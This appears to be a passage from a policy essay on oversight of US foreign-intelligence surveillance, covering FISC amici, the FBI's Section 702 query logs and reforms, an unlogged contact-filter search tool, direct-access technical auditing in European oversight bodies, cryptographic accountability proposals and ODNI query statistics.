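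The advocates' workload looks manageable. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports that the FISC received 352 applications in 2024 (*Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*). If an advocate spent ten hours on each, the work would occupy about two lawyers full time. Urgent cases could go ahead under the existing emergency power, and the advocate could read the file afterwards. The long delay in the 2018 dispute came mostly from the government's appeal.

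Security is a better reason to limit what advocates can see. Every additional reader could leak, and leaking an informer's file might get someone killed. A judge could remove names or require advocates to read the most sensitive papers in a secure room. But the agency should not control that room, because CIA officers searched the network the CIA had provided for Senate investigators.

Giving amici a right of appeal is legally difficult because American courts normally hear appeals only from parties with something at stake, and an amicus has no client. The government could appeal when it lost in 2018, but the amici could not have done so if the court had ruled against them. The Lee–Welch petition would help, although the judges who made a ruling would still decide whether to refer it for review. Congress could at least require them to explain a refusal in writing.

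People also disagree over who should choose the amici. *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (Roy, 2026) proposed giving Congress a part in nominating them, which might broaden the panel but could also turn appointments into party contests. Amici who have worked for the government can still challenge it. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, told the FISC in 2020 that the FBI's planned reforms after the Page case were insufficient, and the court ordered more.

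Amici would gain most from help with investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* includes at least four technologists, so the court could already pair one with a lawyer. Congress could let amici question agency engineers and ask for test searches. In 2008 a lawyer could have read every NSA report to the court on the phone-records programme without learning that most of the numbers on the alert list were unapproved, because the reports were wrong. A technologist who asked to see the list and the approvals for ten numbers picked at random from it would very probably have found out the same day.

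## Recording and justifying searches of collected data

A technologist can check ten approvals at random only if the agency recorded them. For searches of collected data, the usual record is a query log, which lists who searched for what, when and why. The FBI has changed its log several times since 2018, mostly after a court or an auditor found that the log left out something important. The FBI's mistakes are therefore a good guide to what a log needs to contain.

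The FBI's rules set three tests for a search of Section 702 data. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must design the search so that it doesn't retrieve much else. Auditors can apply these tests only to what the agent wrote down or can still remember.

### One entry in the log

Suppose an FBI agent searches for the email address of the machine-tool dealer in Ohio. RISAA requires the FBI to record the search term, the date, the agent's identity and a written statement of the facts behind the search. The FBI's search screen also has fields for whether the term belongs to an American, whether it concerns a sensitive subject such as a politician or journalist, and who approved the search. The table shows a possible complete entry.

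| Field | Entry for the dealer | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| User | The agent's identifier | Whether the agent had current training; whether one person keeps making the same mistake |
| Term and limits | The dealer's address, within one case file | Whether the agent ran the search that the lawyer approved |
| Status | US person; not sensitive | Whether the agent followed the right set of rules |
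| Written reason | "The broker ordered two lathes from this address on 2 March" | Whether specific facts point to foreign intelligence |
| Approver | A field office lawyer, 4 March | Whether the approver had the authority, and whether the approval came first and was still valid |
| Result | Fourteen messages found, three opened | How far the search intruded on the dealer's privacy |
| Later audit | Reviewed on 12 March, no violation | Whether anyone checked, and what followed if the search broke a rule |

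Some errors appear only when an auditor compares the search log with the approval form. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes seven searches for which an agent told a lawyer on the approval form that the subjects were members of the media. RISAA requires the FBI's Deputy Director to approve such searches. The lawyer didn't remind the agent of this, and the agent then ran the searches without marking them as sensitive, so nothing in the log alone would have looked unusual.

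The status field is the weakest part of the entry, because agents fill it in themselves and most of the other protections depend on it. If the agent records the dealer as a foreigner, the agent can search without entering a reason or an approver, and the search is left out of the audit that covers every US person query. In 2021 the Justice Department's auditors found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90 per cent of which recorded an American as a foreigner. Most such mistakes are probably innocent. After RISAA, auditors found 66 in their regular reviews, and one employee relying on outdated guidance made 37 of them. But the FBI also found an employee who had mislabelled an American to read the results without writing a reason.

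The approver field is also weak evidence of approval, because the agent types in the lawyer's name and the date, and auditors have to find the approval form in a separate system to confirm them. The FBI keeps no record of requests that the Deputy Director turns down. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general's office that he had refused several, but the FBI could not supply an example. Without a record of refusals, an auditor can't distinguish a careful approver from one who signs everything. The inspector general recommended recording them, perhaps in a simple spreadsheet. The FBI replied that this would use resources without giving Americans any more privacy, but the purpose of the record would be to check the approver.

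### The FBI's reforms, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center required staff to explain each US person query in writing. The FBI did not, so it had much less to show an auditor. That October the FISC found that, because of repeated improper searches, the FBI's procedures as agents applied them violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It also found the FBI's records inadequate. After the government lost its appeal in 2019, the FBI changed its system to hide an American's messages until the agent gave a reason.

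But the agent could choose the reason from a menu. One option was that the person had been in contact with a target of lawful collection. An agent could select that option without checking anything, and it gave auditors no facts to test. In September 2021 the FISC questioned whether a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts.

Meanwhile the improper searches continued. In 2020 and 2021 FBI staff searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and members of Congress. They also ran batch searches for the names of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst responsible thought foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but the Justice Department found a sufficient foreign connection for only eight of the search terms.

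Many other searches were accidental. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent opted out, because the FBI did not want agents to overlook a threat. Some agents therefore searched Americans' intercepted messages without knowing it.

| Date | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Agents give a reason, often from a menu, before reading an American's messages | The FBI had no record of reasons |
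| June and August 2021 | The systems leave out Section 702 data unless the agent opts in | Accidental searches |
| June 2021 | A lawyer approves any batch of 100 or more queries | One bad decision could produce thousands of violations |
| Autumn 2021 | Agents write the reason in their own words | Menu choices contained no facts |
| March 2022 | Lawyers or senior officials approve searches on sensitive subjects | Searches for members of Congress and other officials |
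| September 2023 | Agents give the reason before the search runs; lawyers approve every batch | Some agents had found ways to read results without giving a reason |
| April 2024 | RISAA requires a lawyer or supervisor to approve each US person query, and the Justice Department to audit each one | Earlier audits had covered only a fraction of searches |

The 2021 changes came late. Lawfare's account of the 2018 case mentions a proposed rule that an FBI lawyer approve some batches of searches before anyone reviewed the Section 702 results. Requiring approval before the searches ran would have given a lawyer the chance to stop the donor batches.

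RISAA allows a search without prior approval when it could help prevent death or serious injury. It also set the audit requirement to end by 20 April 2026. The inspector general recommended that the department keep auditing every US person query even if the requirement ends, and the FBI said it would continue to cooperate.

### Which reforms worked?

Congress asked the Justice Department's inspector general to find out which reforms had helped. Investigators interviewed 26 people, read court opinions, audits and internal messages, and watched demonstrations of the search tools. They relied on the legal judgments of the department's National Security Division rather than reviewing individual searches themselves. The division knows the subject best, but the inspector general would probably also miss any type of violation that its lawyers had overlooked.

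In its October 2025 report, the inspector general's office concluded that the FBI had put all of RISAA's changes into effect and no longer seemed to be running improper searches on a large scale. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard had fallen from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to under 1 per cent. The office credited lawyers' approvals, written reasons, the opt-in setting, training and outside oversight. It also warned that the period it examined, one year from 20 April 2024, was too short to show that the improvement would last.

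The FBI's opt-in setting, rule on large batches and written reasons were all introduced within about six months, so their effects are hard to separate. In 2022 the FISC called the opt-in setting the only apparent explanation for a steep fall in US person queries. That was probably too confident, because lawyers had begun approving large batches in the same months. The earlier total was also unusually high because one investigation of foreign hackers had involved a great many batch searches.

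Batches also distort the error rate. Suppose agents run 1,000 separate searches, 20 of them improper, and one improper batch of 19,000 names. About 95 per cent of the searches break the rules (19,020 of 20,000). If a lawyer stops the batch, the rate falls to 2 per cent, although the agents are no better at judging individual searches.

The evidence for batch approval is still the strongest. From 2019 to 2021, auditors traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches. After lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023, the auditors checked them all and found only two queries that failed the standard. But FBI staff ran about 30 batches in the next 21 months, down from about 50 every three months in 2022. The rule may have worked largely by discouraging staff from running batches, which is fine if most of them were unnecessary.

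Written reasons make auditing easier, because agents may not remember weeks later why they ran a search. The inspector general also thought that writing the reason made agents consider the legal standard before searching. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of the other changes.

One mid-sized field office has gone further and, since June 2023, has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. Staff there told the investigators that the lawyers could manage the work and that agents liked the "top cover" it gave them. If the whole FBI did this, agents would have no reason to mislabel an American as a foreigner, because the same requirements would apply to both. Other witnesses worried about the burden on staff who run dozens or hundreds of searches, so the FBI could try it in a few larger offices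 first.

### Searches that agents don't run

Several FBI and Justice Department officials shared the worry of PCLOB's staff that agents were avoiding searches they ought to run. They blamed the long approval form, repeated audits and fear of discipline, which some staff called "FISA jail". The fear of discipline seems exaggerated. By November 2024 the FBI had ruled on more than 800 cases under its accountability rules and found negligence in six. It had referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

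The evidence that agents are holding back from searches is weak. None of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so, though they had heard of colleagues who were. The FBI, the Justice Department's lawyers and the inspector general had not analysed why the number of searches fell. A query log can't show whether reluctance was the reason, because it records only the searches that agents ran. A better test would be to give experienced agents a sample of closed case files, ask which searches they would have made, and compare their answers with the log.

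Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that a warrant requirement would remove agents' fear, because a judge would simply refuse an agent with a weak case. That might help nervous agents but would not help those who find the paperwork too slow.

The inspector general agreed that some of the auditing was wasteful, because the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing and the National Security Division were both reviewing every US person query. The report recommended that the office look at what the division didn't cover, but the office was poorly equipped to take on new work. Its national security unit had three employees and three contractors, and the contract was due to end in 2026. After the FBI announced its merger plan, the office's assistant director resigned in April 2025 and an acting section chief in the Inspection Division took over. The inspector general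 could not yet say how much this demotion would matter.

### A search that left no record

The division's audits had missed an entire type of search, which agents made with the filter Goitein criticised. An agent looking at the Istanbul broker's account could pick the Ohio dealer from a list of the broker's contacts and read his messages.

According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion, the Justice Department found that choosing a contact started a new search of the raw data, with that person's account as the search term, rather than only sorting earlier results. The system had not prompted users for a reason or an approval, because the FBI had not counted this as a query.

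The division's lawyers cannot access the system themselves. They work mainly from logs the FBI sends each week. They have found problems of this kind by watching FBI staff use the system during visits and training sessions. They learned of the filter around August 2024 and promptly told the FISC. The FBI did not switch it off until early 2025, after the lawyers had decided that it produced queries. If the FBI had suspended the filter or begun recording its use in August, the gap in its records would have stopped growing then.

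The division thought that most of the unrecorded searches would have met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed an earlier search. This argument is weak for searches about Americans, because the rules require specific facts for each search term, and an agent may have good reasons to read the broker's mail but none to single out the dealer. The division accepted that the searches probably broke the rules on approval, reasons and records. It found no sign that agents had used the filter on sensitive subjects or only to look for evidence of crime, but it had little chance of finding any without records.

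The inspector general's office described all this openly, but in a separate section on the FBI's outdated technology. The audit figures that support its main conclusion leave out the filter searches, and none of its four recommendations deals with the filter. Its conclusion therefore applies only to the searches the FBI recorded. Just Security is right that the true rate of violations is unknown, but that doesn't show that agents misused the filter.

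The inspector general also reported that the FBI changed the filter, a fact its critics often omit. Choosing a contact now counts as a query and brings up the usual questions. The division approved the new version, and the FBI turned it back on later in 2025.

Software can also act without an FBI agent's involvement. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described an automatic alert that marked messages it classified as empty. The FBI's system could then treat a marked message as reviewed and keep it past its deletion date. The FBI switched off the alert in October 2024 but could not tell which existing marks the alert had made. The user field in a log should therefore identify software as well as people. This will matter more if agencies let language models run searches.

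### What the press reports about the 2026 ruling

In March 2026 the FISC reportedly objected to similar filters in a classified ruling, which the public knows about only through journalists and their sources. An anonymous source cited in Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) said the judge was concerned about filters that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on raw data. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of a New York Times report, the agencies may no longer use filters to pick out the messages of specific people who have been in contact with foreigners.

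The Brennan Center, drawing on the Times and the Washington Post, adds that the FBI, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, had been using a second filter after the first was shut down. It says the NSA and the CIA reportedly had similar tools. *Senators*, relaying an October WIRED report, states that the filters bypassed the required approvals, written reasons and records. Demand Progress, a campaign group, claims that the government kept no audit trail of these searches.

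These accounts are consistent, but several repeat the same reporting in the Times. They also leave unclear whether the second filter is a separate tool or the repaired version of the first. If it is separate, the FBI fixed one route to Americans' messages and overlooked another. If it is the repaired version, the judge rejected a solution that the Justice Department considered lawful.

In April the department was appealing against the limits on the filters, according to The Western Journal, again citing the Times. Neither the government's argument nor a decision on the appeal appears to be public. The government could reasonably argue that an analyst who may read all of the broker's mail needs some way to organise it, and that asking a lawyer to approve every click would be absurd. The court could meet this concern by distinguishing filters that single out an American, such as the dealer's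 name, from those that don't, such as date or language.

### Recording at the data store

The FBI's log failed because the system made a full record only when an agent used a function that its designers had classified as a query. Any new button on the search screen could therefore allow searches without a full record. A Just Security article recommends that Congress require the government to show that no other search tools escape the rules. That would be useful, but a list of tools soon goes out of date.

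A safer design would keep the log at the data store, the system that holds the messages, because search boxes, filters and automatic alerts all have to request messages from it. The store would record who or what made each request, the terms used and the messages returned. The search screen would still have to collect the agent's reason and the lawyer's approval, because the store doesn't have that information. Each request would carry a number linking it to the reason and approval.

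Auditors could then compare the two sets of records. If the store received 1,000 requests in a week and the search screen had recorded explanations for 940, the auditors would have 60 to investigate. Those 60 would include, from the first week, any requests from a filter that nobody had thought of as a search. The agency wouldn't have to settle the legal definition of a query in advance. If a court later decided that a certain kind of click was a query, auditors could go back and count those clicks.

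This works only if the store does the filtering. If the agent's computer downloaded the broker's whole mailbox and filtered it locally, the store would record one large request and nothing about the dealer. Where local copies are unavoidable, the software should record each message the agent opens.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because they contain the names of people under suspicion and sometimes parts of their messages. The FBI told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that its existing records of staff activity on its computers probably included some raw intercepted material. The FBI had not been enforcing the requirement that staff complete training before seeing those records. Agencies therefore need rules for access to the logs and a record of that access.

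FBI staff described their current search system to the inspector general as "antiquated" and "brittle", and it cannot support some improvements. The FBI plans to move the Section 702 data to a new system but had no firm date as of October 2025. Building the log into the new system would probably be much easier than adding it to the old one, and Congress could require the log before it pays for the move.

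## Technical auditors and cryptographic checks

A query log contains only what the agency's software recorded, and the software may be wrong. Overseers can test the software themselves if they employ engineers who can log in to the agency's systems. Cryptographers have also proposed a way for the public to verify parts of a secret process without seeing the secrets.

### Testing the agency's systems

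*Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, 2019), a study for a Berlin think tank, defines direct access as the ability to log in to an agency's working systems and retrieve and analyse data the overseer chooses. It lists six European bodies that had such access, in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Swiss overseers could connect from their own offices, while British, Danish and Norwegian inspectors used terminals on the agencies' premises. Some material may stay closed even to these overseers, as it does to most of an agency's staff.

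Direct access lets engineers test the filters that many agencies must use to remove legally protected communications, such as those of their own citizens or of lawyers and clients. An engineer can list identifiers that should never get through the filter, such as phone numbers with the domestic country code, and run a program that searches the stored data for them. She doesn't have to tell the agency what is on the list. Each match is either a fault or an exception that the agency must explain.

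The choice of identifiers affects what a search can find. When the NSA confused Washington's area code with Egypt's country code in 2008, a search for the American country code might have found nothing, because the system had apparently treated the numbers as Egyptian. A search for calls between well-known Washington numbers, such as government switchboards, would have been more likely to succeed.

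Engineers can also monitor deletion without reading anyone's messages. Vieth and Wetzling suggest looking for unusual patterns in an agency's deletion records. After the FBI's faulty software update in November 2020, the daily count of deleted emails and chats should have dropped sharply. Engineers might have spotted the problem on a simple chart long before the Bureau had wrongly kept 72 million items.

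Searching a query log for suspicious behaviour is harder. Suppose analysts run a million searches a year and 100 are improper. A program that catches 90 per cent of the improper searches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, too many for inspectors to investigate. Vieth and Wetzling recognise this danger and treat unusual patterns mainly as a guide to whom inspectors should talk to. Some software can replay a user's searches in order, which may reveal an innocent explanation.

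Emil Bock Greve, who ran the Danish oversight board's secretariat, told the two researchers that overseers must check that logs are complete and correct. An engineer could do this by running ten known searches through every button and filter, then looking for them in the log. If someone had tried this with the FBI's contact filter, they would have found the missing entries almost immediately.

Agencies object that they already run such tests and that an overseer's engineers would duplicate the work. Vieth and Wetzling accept that agencies have far more experience of analysing logs, but think it would be a mistake to rely on the agencies' results without an independent check. This seems right, particularly for tests that take little effort, like the ten searches.

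An inspector's searches on a live system may leave traces in the agency's own log, from which the agency could work out what she is looking for. Working on an exported copy avoids this and stops the agency from altering the records afterwards. But a copy soon goes out of date, and it creates another store of secrets to protect. The two researchers recommend using both the live system and a copy.

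### Four overseers and what they found

The Dutch CTIVD has direct access to all relevant systems of the two services it oversees, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, it had 30 people in early 2026 and a budget of about €4 million. Its staff have legal, technical and operational backgrounds. At least twice a year, they sample the services' systems to check how the services decide whether to report unknown software flaws or keep them secret temporarily.

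In 2023 the committee began a continuing inquiry into how the services handle data, which led it to investigate bulk datasets more closely. These are large collections of data, mostly about people whom the services are not investigating and never will. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), published in July, found that the services' records of which employees had seen which data were an inadequate safeguard against unauthorised use. Some employees had access to sensitive data without the required authorisation, according to NL Times' *Dutch intelligence agencies accused of privacy breaches in large-scale data processing* (2026).

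In their reply, AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*, the responsible ministers agreed to extend the logging but warned that it would take time and that the level of detail would depend on what was technically feasible. They also pointed out that the services had found some of the weaknesses themselves and had reported incidents to the committee. Even with direct access, an engineer can't reconstruct who opened a file if no system recorded it. CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026) reported that the services' use of AI was also growing faster than the safeguards on it.

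A lack of office space has also held the committee back. In 2022 the government promised it ten more posts to supervise the temporary law on hacking and interception, but it could not fill them all until 2025. The CTIVD's binding supervision of that law was not fully running until 1 October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect. Its ordinary supervision continued in the meantime, but part of the review meant to make up for less prior approval was missing.

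In the United Kingdom, IPCO's inspectors can take random samples from the system MI5 staff use to request access to bulk communications data, or search it for every request containing a word such as "journalist". The Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts created by statute, advises IPCO on technology but does not carry out inspections. Sir Bernard Silverman, then its chair, wrote in a preface to Vieth and Wetzling's study that the panel met the need for outside technical advice "in small part".

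IPCO had access to MI5's request system but learned about the agency's unlawful data storage from MI5 itself. The fault was in how MI5 handled data after obtaining it, so inspectors could have read every request without noticing the problem. Inspectors had more success with ordinary files in 2022, when they found the record authorising Officer 2 to tell a journalist about Agent X.

Germany's Independent Control Council has six judges and a separate administrative arm that can inspect the foreign intelligence service's files, premises and systems. The law allowed its predecessor, the Independent Committee, to check at random whether data shared with foreign partners broke a ban on industrial espionage, but Vieth and Wetzling found that the committee lacked the equipment and access to search terms needed for these checks. The new council has much stronger powers, but the public has little evidence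 of what its inspections have found.

Denmark's oversight board has five members and a small secretariat. In August 2020 it announced that the military intelligence service had withheld crucial information from it and had given it false information since 2014. The board had direct access but relied on material from whistleblowers for this finding. In December 2021 a commission of inquiry found no grounds for criticising the service. Most of the commission's report is secret, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

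A lack of money may partly explain these gaps. Vieth and Wetzling put the budget of Germany's federal intelligence agencies at roughly €1.4 billion in 2018. The secretariat serving two of the country's main oversight bodies had €3 million, or about 0.2 per cent of that, although other German overseers had their own budgets.

### What a sample of 300 can find

Suppose 1 per cent of an agency's records contain a violation. If an engineer draws 300 records at random, the chance that at least one of them contains a violation is:

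1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This assumes she recognises every violation she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 78 per cent.

She also has to choose the records individually. Suppose an agency creates 100 records a day, and every record from four days of the year, about 1.1 per cent of the total, breaks the rules. Inspectors who read everything from three randomly chosen days will also see 300 records, but they have only about a 3 per cent chance of picking one of those four days. Direct access helps because a program can draw 300 records from the whole year as easily as from three days.

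Which systems the sample covers matters even more. If an agency had ten systems of equal size, and all the violations were in the tenth, where they affected 10 per cent of records, a random sample of 300 records from all ten systems would have a 95 per cent chance of including a violation. But if the tenth system were missing from the engineer's list, she would find no violations, however many records she read. She might then report that violations probably affect fewer than 1 per cent of records. That would be true of the nine systems she knew about, but every record in the tenth could be unlawful without changing her result.

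Overseers should therefore check the list of systems before they draw a sample. This can take months. The NSA spent more than four months identifying the systems that stored or searched its upstream data. Engineers could compare the agency's list with its network connections and backup schedules to look for data stores missing from the list. The CTIVD also recommended that the Dutch services explore automated data lineage, which traces each piece of data from its origin to its final use. The ministers agreed to investigate, but warned that the research would be complex and that a full trace might need a lot of storage.

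### Commitments, proofs and secret totals

An agency could still alter its records before the engineers arrive, and the engineers can't show the public what they saw. Cryptography could help with both problems. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system for criminal investigations in the United States, where judges issue secret orders for data held by companies such as Google. It would work as follows:

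1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, a list that participants can add to but nobody can edit. The commitment is a string of characters computed from the order and a long random number. It reveals nothing about the order, but the judge cannot later pass off a different order as the original.
2. The police send their request to the company. They post a commitment to the request along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case the statement could be that the email address in the request matches the one in the judge's order.
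3. The company checks the judge's signature and the police's entry on the ledger. It then hands over the data and posts its own commitment, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. When the period of secrecy ends, the judge releases the order and the random number. Anyone can recompute the string and confirm that it matches the original entry.

Without the random number, a suspect could guess the contents of an order against himself, compute the string and look for it on the ledger. The police can also hide which order they are relying on by proving that the address matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders.

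The judges could publish national totals without telling one another their own figures by using multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together while keeping their inputs secret. Suppose one judge has issued seven orders, another has issued five, and three courts will add them up. The first judge splits 7 into 41, 88 and 78, which add up to 207, and the second splits 5 into 63, 20 and 22, which add up to 105. Everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum, so the pieces still stand for 7 and 5. Each court receives one piece from each judge and adds its pieces together. The results are 04, 08 and 00, which add up to the correct total of 12. No court learns either judge's number, because each piece looks random on its own. In the full design, each judge would send pieces to twelve federal appeals courts, and the numbers would stay secret unless all twelve were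 compromised.

Frankle and colleagues built prototypes of the proofs and the totals and tested them on a computer with 16 processor cores.

| Task | Size of test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Total, all judges computing together | 300 judges | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Total, through twelve appeals courts | 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Creating a proof | Messages of up to 1,232 bytes | A few seconds to about 2 minutes |
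| Checking that two commitments match | Largest message | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 commitments | Largest message | About a third of a second |

The time given for the twelve courts is counted from when they have received all the pieces. More complicated questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders to Google, took much longer to answer, but still a reasonable time for a report published once or twice a year. The researchers used made-up figures and simulated all the judges on one machine, so they did not test how the system would cope with real courts and unreliable connections.

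Even so, computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If the US government had to create a two-minute proof for each of its 349,823 Section 702 targets, one such computer would need about 486 days, so two could finish within a year. Checking all the proofs would take about 33 hours. The technology has also matured since 2018. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge proofs to its digital wallet so that people could prove their age without revealing their identity.

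The proofs depend on a set of keys that someone has to generate using secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and bodies from other branches of government, generate the keys together. The keys are safe as long as at least one institution destroys its share of the secret numbers.

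### Proof of obedience to a secret law

In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), Goldwasser and Park applied similar methods to the FISC. Their scheme uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that an agency's recorded actions are consistent with court rulings that the public can't read. Goldwasser and Park wrote that it could run on Ethereum, a public blockchain, without a government-run ledger.

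This scheme would stop the government from quietly rewriting a ruling later and would let people count the rulings that were still secret, but they still wouldn't know what those rulings allowed. A proof that the NSA had obeyed the FISC's interpretation of "relevant" would have been valid even while the agency was collecting almost every American's phone records. The scheme would also do little to satisfy the European human rights rule that people must be able to find out what the law is, which Britain broke by using section 94 in secret.

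### Actions that nobody enters

The most serious weakness is that a ledger contains only what people put in it. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make the entries match real events, so they rely partly on the participants to watch one another. If the police ask for one account and post a commitment to another, the company can see the difference and tell the judge. But if the police and the company cooperate, they can leave out an entry or post a consistent set of false ones. The final safeguard is the criminal trial, where a judge can refuse evidence that lacks the proper entries.

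These protections are much weaker in foreign intelligence. When an agency searches data it already holds, no company is there to notice a missing entry, and most of the results never reach a courtroom. The scheme would not have detected the FBI's use of its contact filter, because the Bureau did not count this as a query and so would have posted nothing to the ledger. Every proof on the ledger would still have been valid.

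Cryptography also can't establish that an entry is true or that a decision was sensible. For example, proving that two email addresses match doesn't prove that an agent had good reason to suspect the person who used them. MI5 could have posted a commitment to its false statement about Agent X and opened it years later without any sign of a problem. The commitment would at least have prevented anyone from changing the statement.

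The timing of entries could also give secrets away. If a court that normally posts two commitments a week posts 40 on the day after an attack, the attackers' associates may guess why. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges could post anonymously or through a higher court. An intelligence agency could post a single commitment each day covering all its entries, however many there were.

Omissions from the ledger become harder if nobody can get the data without making an entry. Web browsers such as Chrome already enforce a similar rule, rejecting many websites' security certificates unless they come with evidence that someone has submitted them to public logs. An agency's data store could likewise withhold messages until it received proof of a ledger entry. Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh proposed a related design in 2014, in which cryptography prevents investigators from reading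 data without legal authority.

A system like this would probably have caught the FBI's filter, but engineers would still have to check that nobody had kept another copy of the data elsewhere. They would also need to inspect the software, since whoever maintains the store could add a way around the lock.

No intelligence agency appears to have announced that it uses such a scheme. Judge Stephen Smith's proposal for a public cover sheet on each secret order had inspired the work. In an announcement by MIT CSAIL (2018), the computer science laboratory where several of the researchers worked, Smith said he hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea "once this proof of concept becomes reality". Courts and agencies have had little reason to adopt a system that is complicated, unfamiliar and likely to expose their mistakes.

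The FBI could start with a much simpler step, computing a commitment to each day's query log and sending it to the FISC every night. The court would need to store only a short string. If an auditor later received a log that didn't match, she would know that someone had changed it. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets. Combined with a few test searches by an engineer who doesn't work for the FBI, it would make altered and missing entries much harder to hide.

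## Public statistics and the measurement of oversight

The public can't see the FBI's query log, so most people have to judge the Bureau's searches from the yearly totals in ODNI's transparency reports. These reports put the FBI's US person queries of Section 702 data at up to 3.4 million in 2021, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Queries did fall, but the 2021 figure follows a different counting rule from the others, and changes to the FBI's software account for much of the drop.

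### Why the FBI's total fell

In its report for 2021, ODNI counted every query, so an agent who searched for the same email address five times added five to the total. Batches of queries that included even one American inflated the total, so ODNI reported it as "fewer than 3,394,053".

A year later the FBI switched to counting each search term once. ODNI published the 2022 totals under both methods (204,090 queries and 119,383 different terms) and recalculated the two previous years. The new method still overcounts batches.

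| Year to November | Every query | Different terms | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 | Huge batches in the first half; new default setting and approval of large batches in the second |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 | First full year under the new settings |
| 2023 | Not given | 57,094 | From September, reasons before each search and approval of every batch |
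| 2024 | Not given | 5,518 | RISAA, from April |
| 2025 | Not given | 7,413 | First full year under RISAA |

The number of terms fell by 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Just Security instead compares the 204,090 queries of 2022 with the 57,094 terms of 2023, which gives a fall of 72 per cent. It also says that the new count of terms approximates the number of Americans searched for, but one American may account for several terms.

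The counting rule makes little difference to the steepest fall, from 2021 to 2022, which was 94 per cent under the old rule and 96 per cent under the new one. A single investigation matters much more, because the FBI ran about 1.9 million queries for possible victims of Russian hackers in the first half of 2021. ODNI attributes most of that year's increase to these queries, which fits the total rise of about 2.07 million. PCLOB's staff attribute almost all of the 3.17 million queries in that half-year to a few batches by one user. That claim seems too strong, because ODNI's figure leaves nearly 1.3 million queries unexplained.

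Those 1.3 million queries are a better baseline for judging the FBI's reforms. In the second half of the year the FBI ran 223,041 queries, 82 per cent fewer. But the default setting changed that summer, so many of the queries that disappeared were probably ones agents had never meant to run on intercepted messages. The fall is therefore weak evidence that agents had become more careful.

A new rule requiring agents to justify a search before running it can't explain most of the next drop, to 57,094 search terms. ODNI gave the rule as one possible reason, the Dayton Daily News reported, but it began only in September 2023, and the reporting year ended in November. The FBI had averaged about 9,950 terms a month in 2022. Even if agents had stopped searching altogether for those three months, the total would have fallen by only about 30,000, less than half the actual drop of more than 62,000.

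Agents' own choices were probably the main cause of the 90 per cent fall in queries from 2023 to 2024, since the counting rule and the default setting stayed the same. But fewer queries don't necessarily mean that agents read fewer of Americans' messages. The Justice Department told PCLOB's staff of anecdotal evidence that some FBI employees were reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. An agent who reads all of the Istanbul broker's mail will see the Ohio dealer's messages without adding to the total. The totals for 2024 and 2025 also omit searches made with the FBI's filter tool.

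The total number of queries rose by 34 per cent in 2025, but the number that returned Section 702 data seems to have stayed about the same. There were 5,518 queries in 2024, and Nextgov/FCW reported that 38 per cent of them returned such data, which is about 2,097. The figure for 2025 was about 2,076.

A few batches could explain the whole rise in FBI queries in 2025. According to ODNI, the FBI ran 3,486 queries in batches that year, while the total grew by only 1,895. ODNI gives no batch figure for 2024, so outsiders can't check whether batches caused the rise.

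ODNI has also begun to publish estimates of whom the FBI searches for. In 2025, 3,934 terms concerned targets or subjects of FBI investigations, and the 786 protective searches concerned people such as possible victims of hacking. About 2,700 terms, more than a third of the total, fall in neither group. Some are unclassified because the FBI started keeping these records only in January 2025, or because agents were unsure whether a search was protective. Others presumably concerned people like the dealer, who had dealings with a target but was not under investigation himself.

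### The rise in sensitive searches

FBI searches on sensitive subjects, meaning political, religious and media organisations and their prominent members, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. PCLOB's staff obtained these figures from ODNI, but they do not appear in ODNI's own table of FBI queries. The 2024 figure includes seven searches on academics, a category the FBI has since dropped, so the comparable increase is from 220 to 839.

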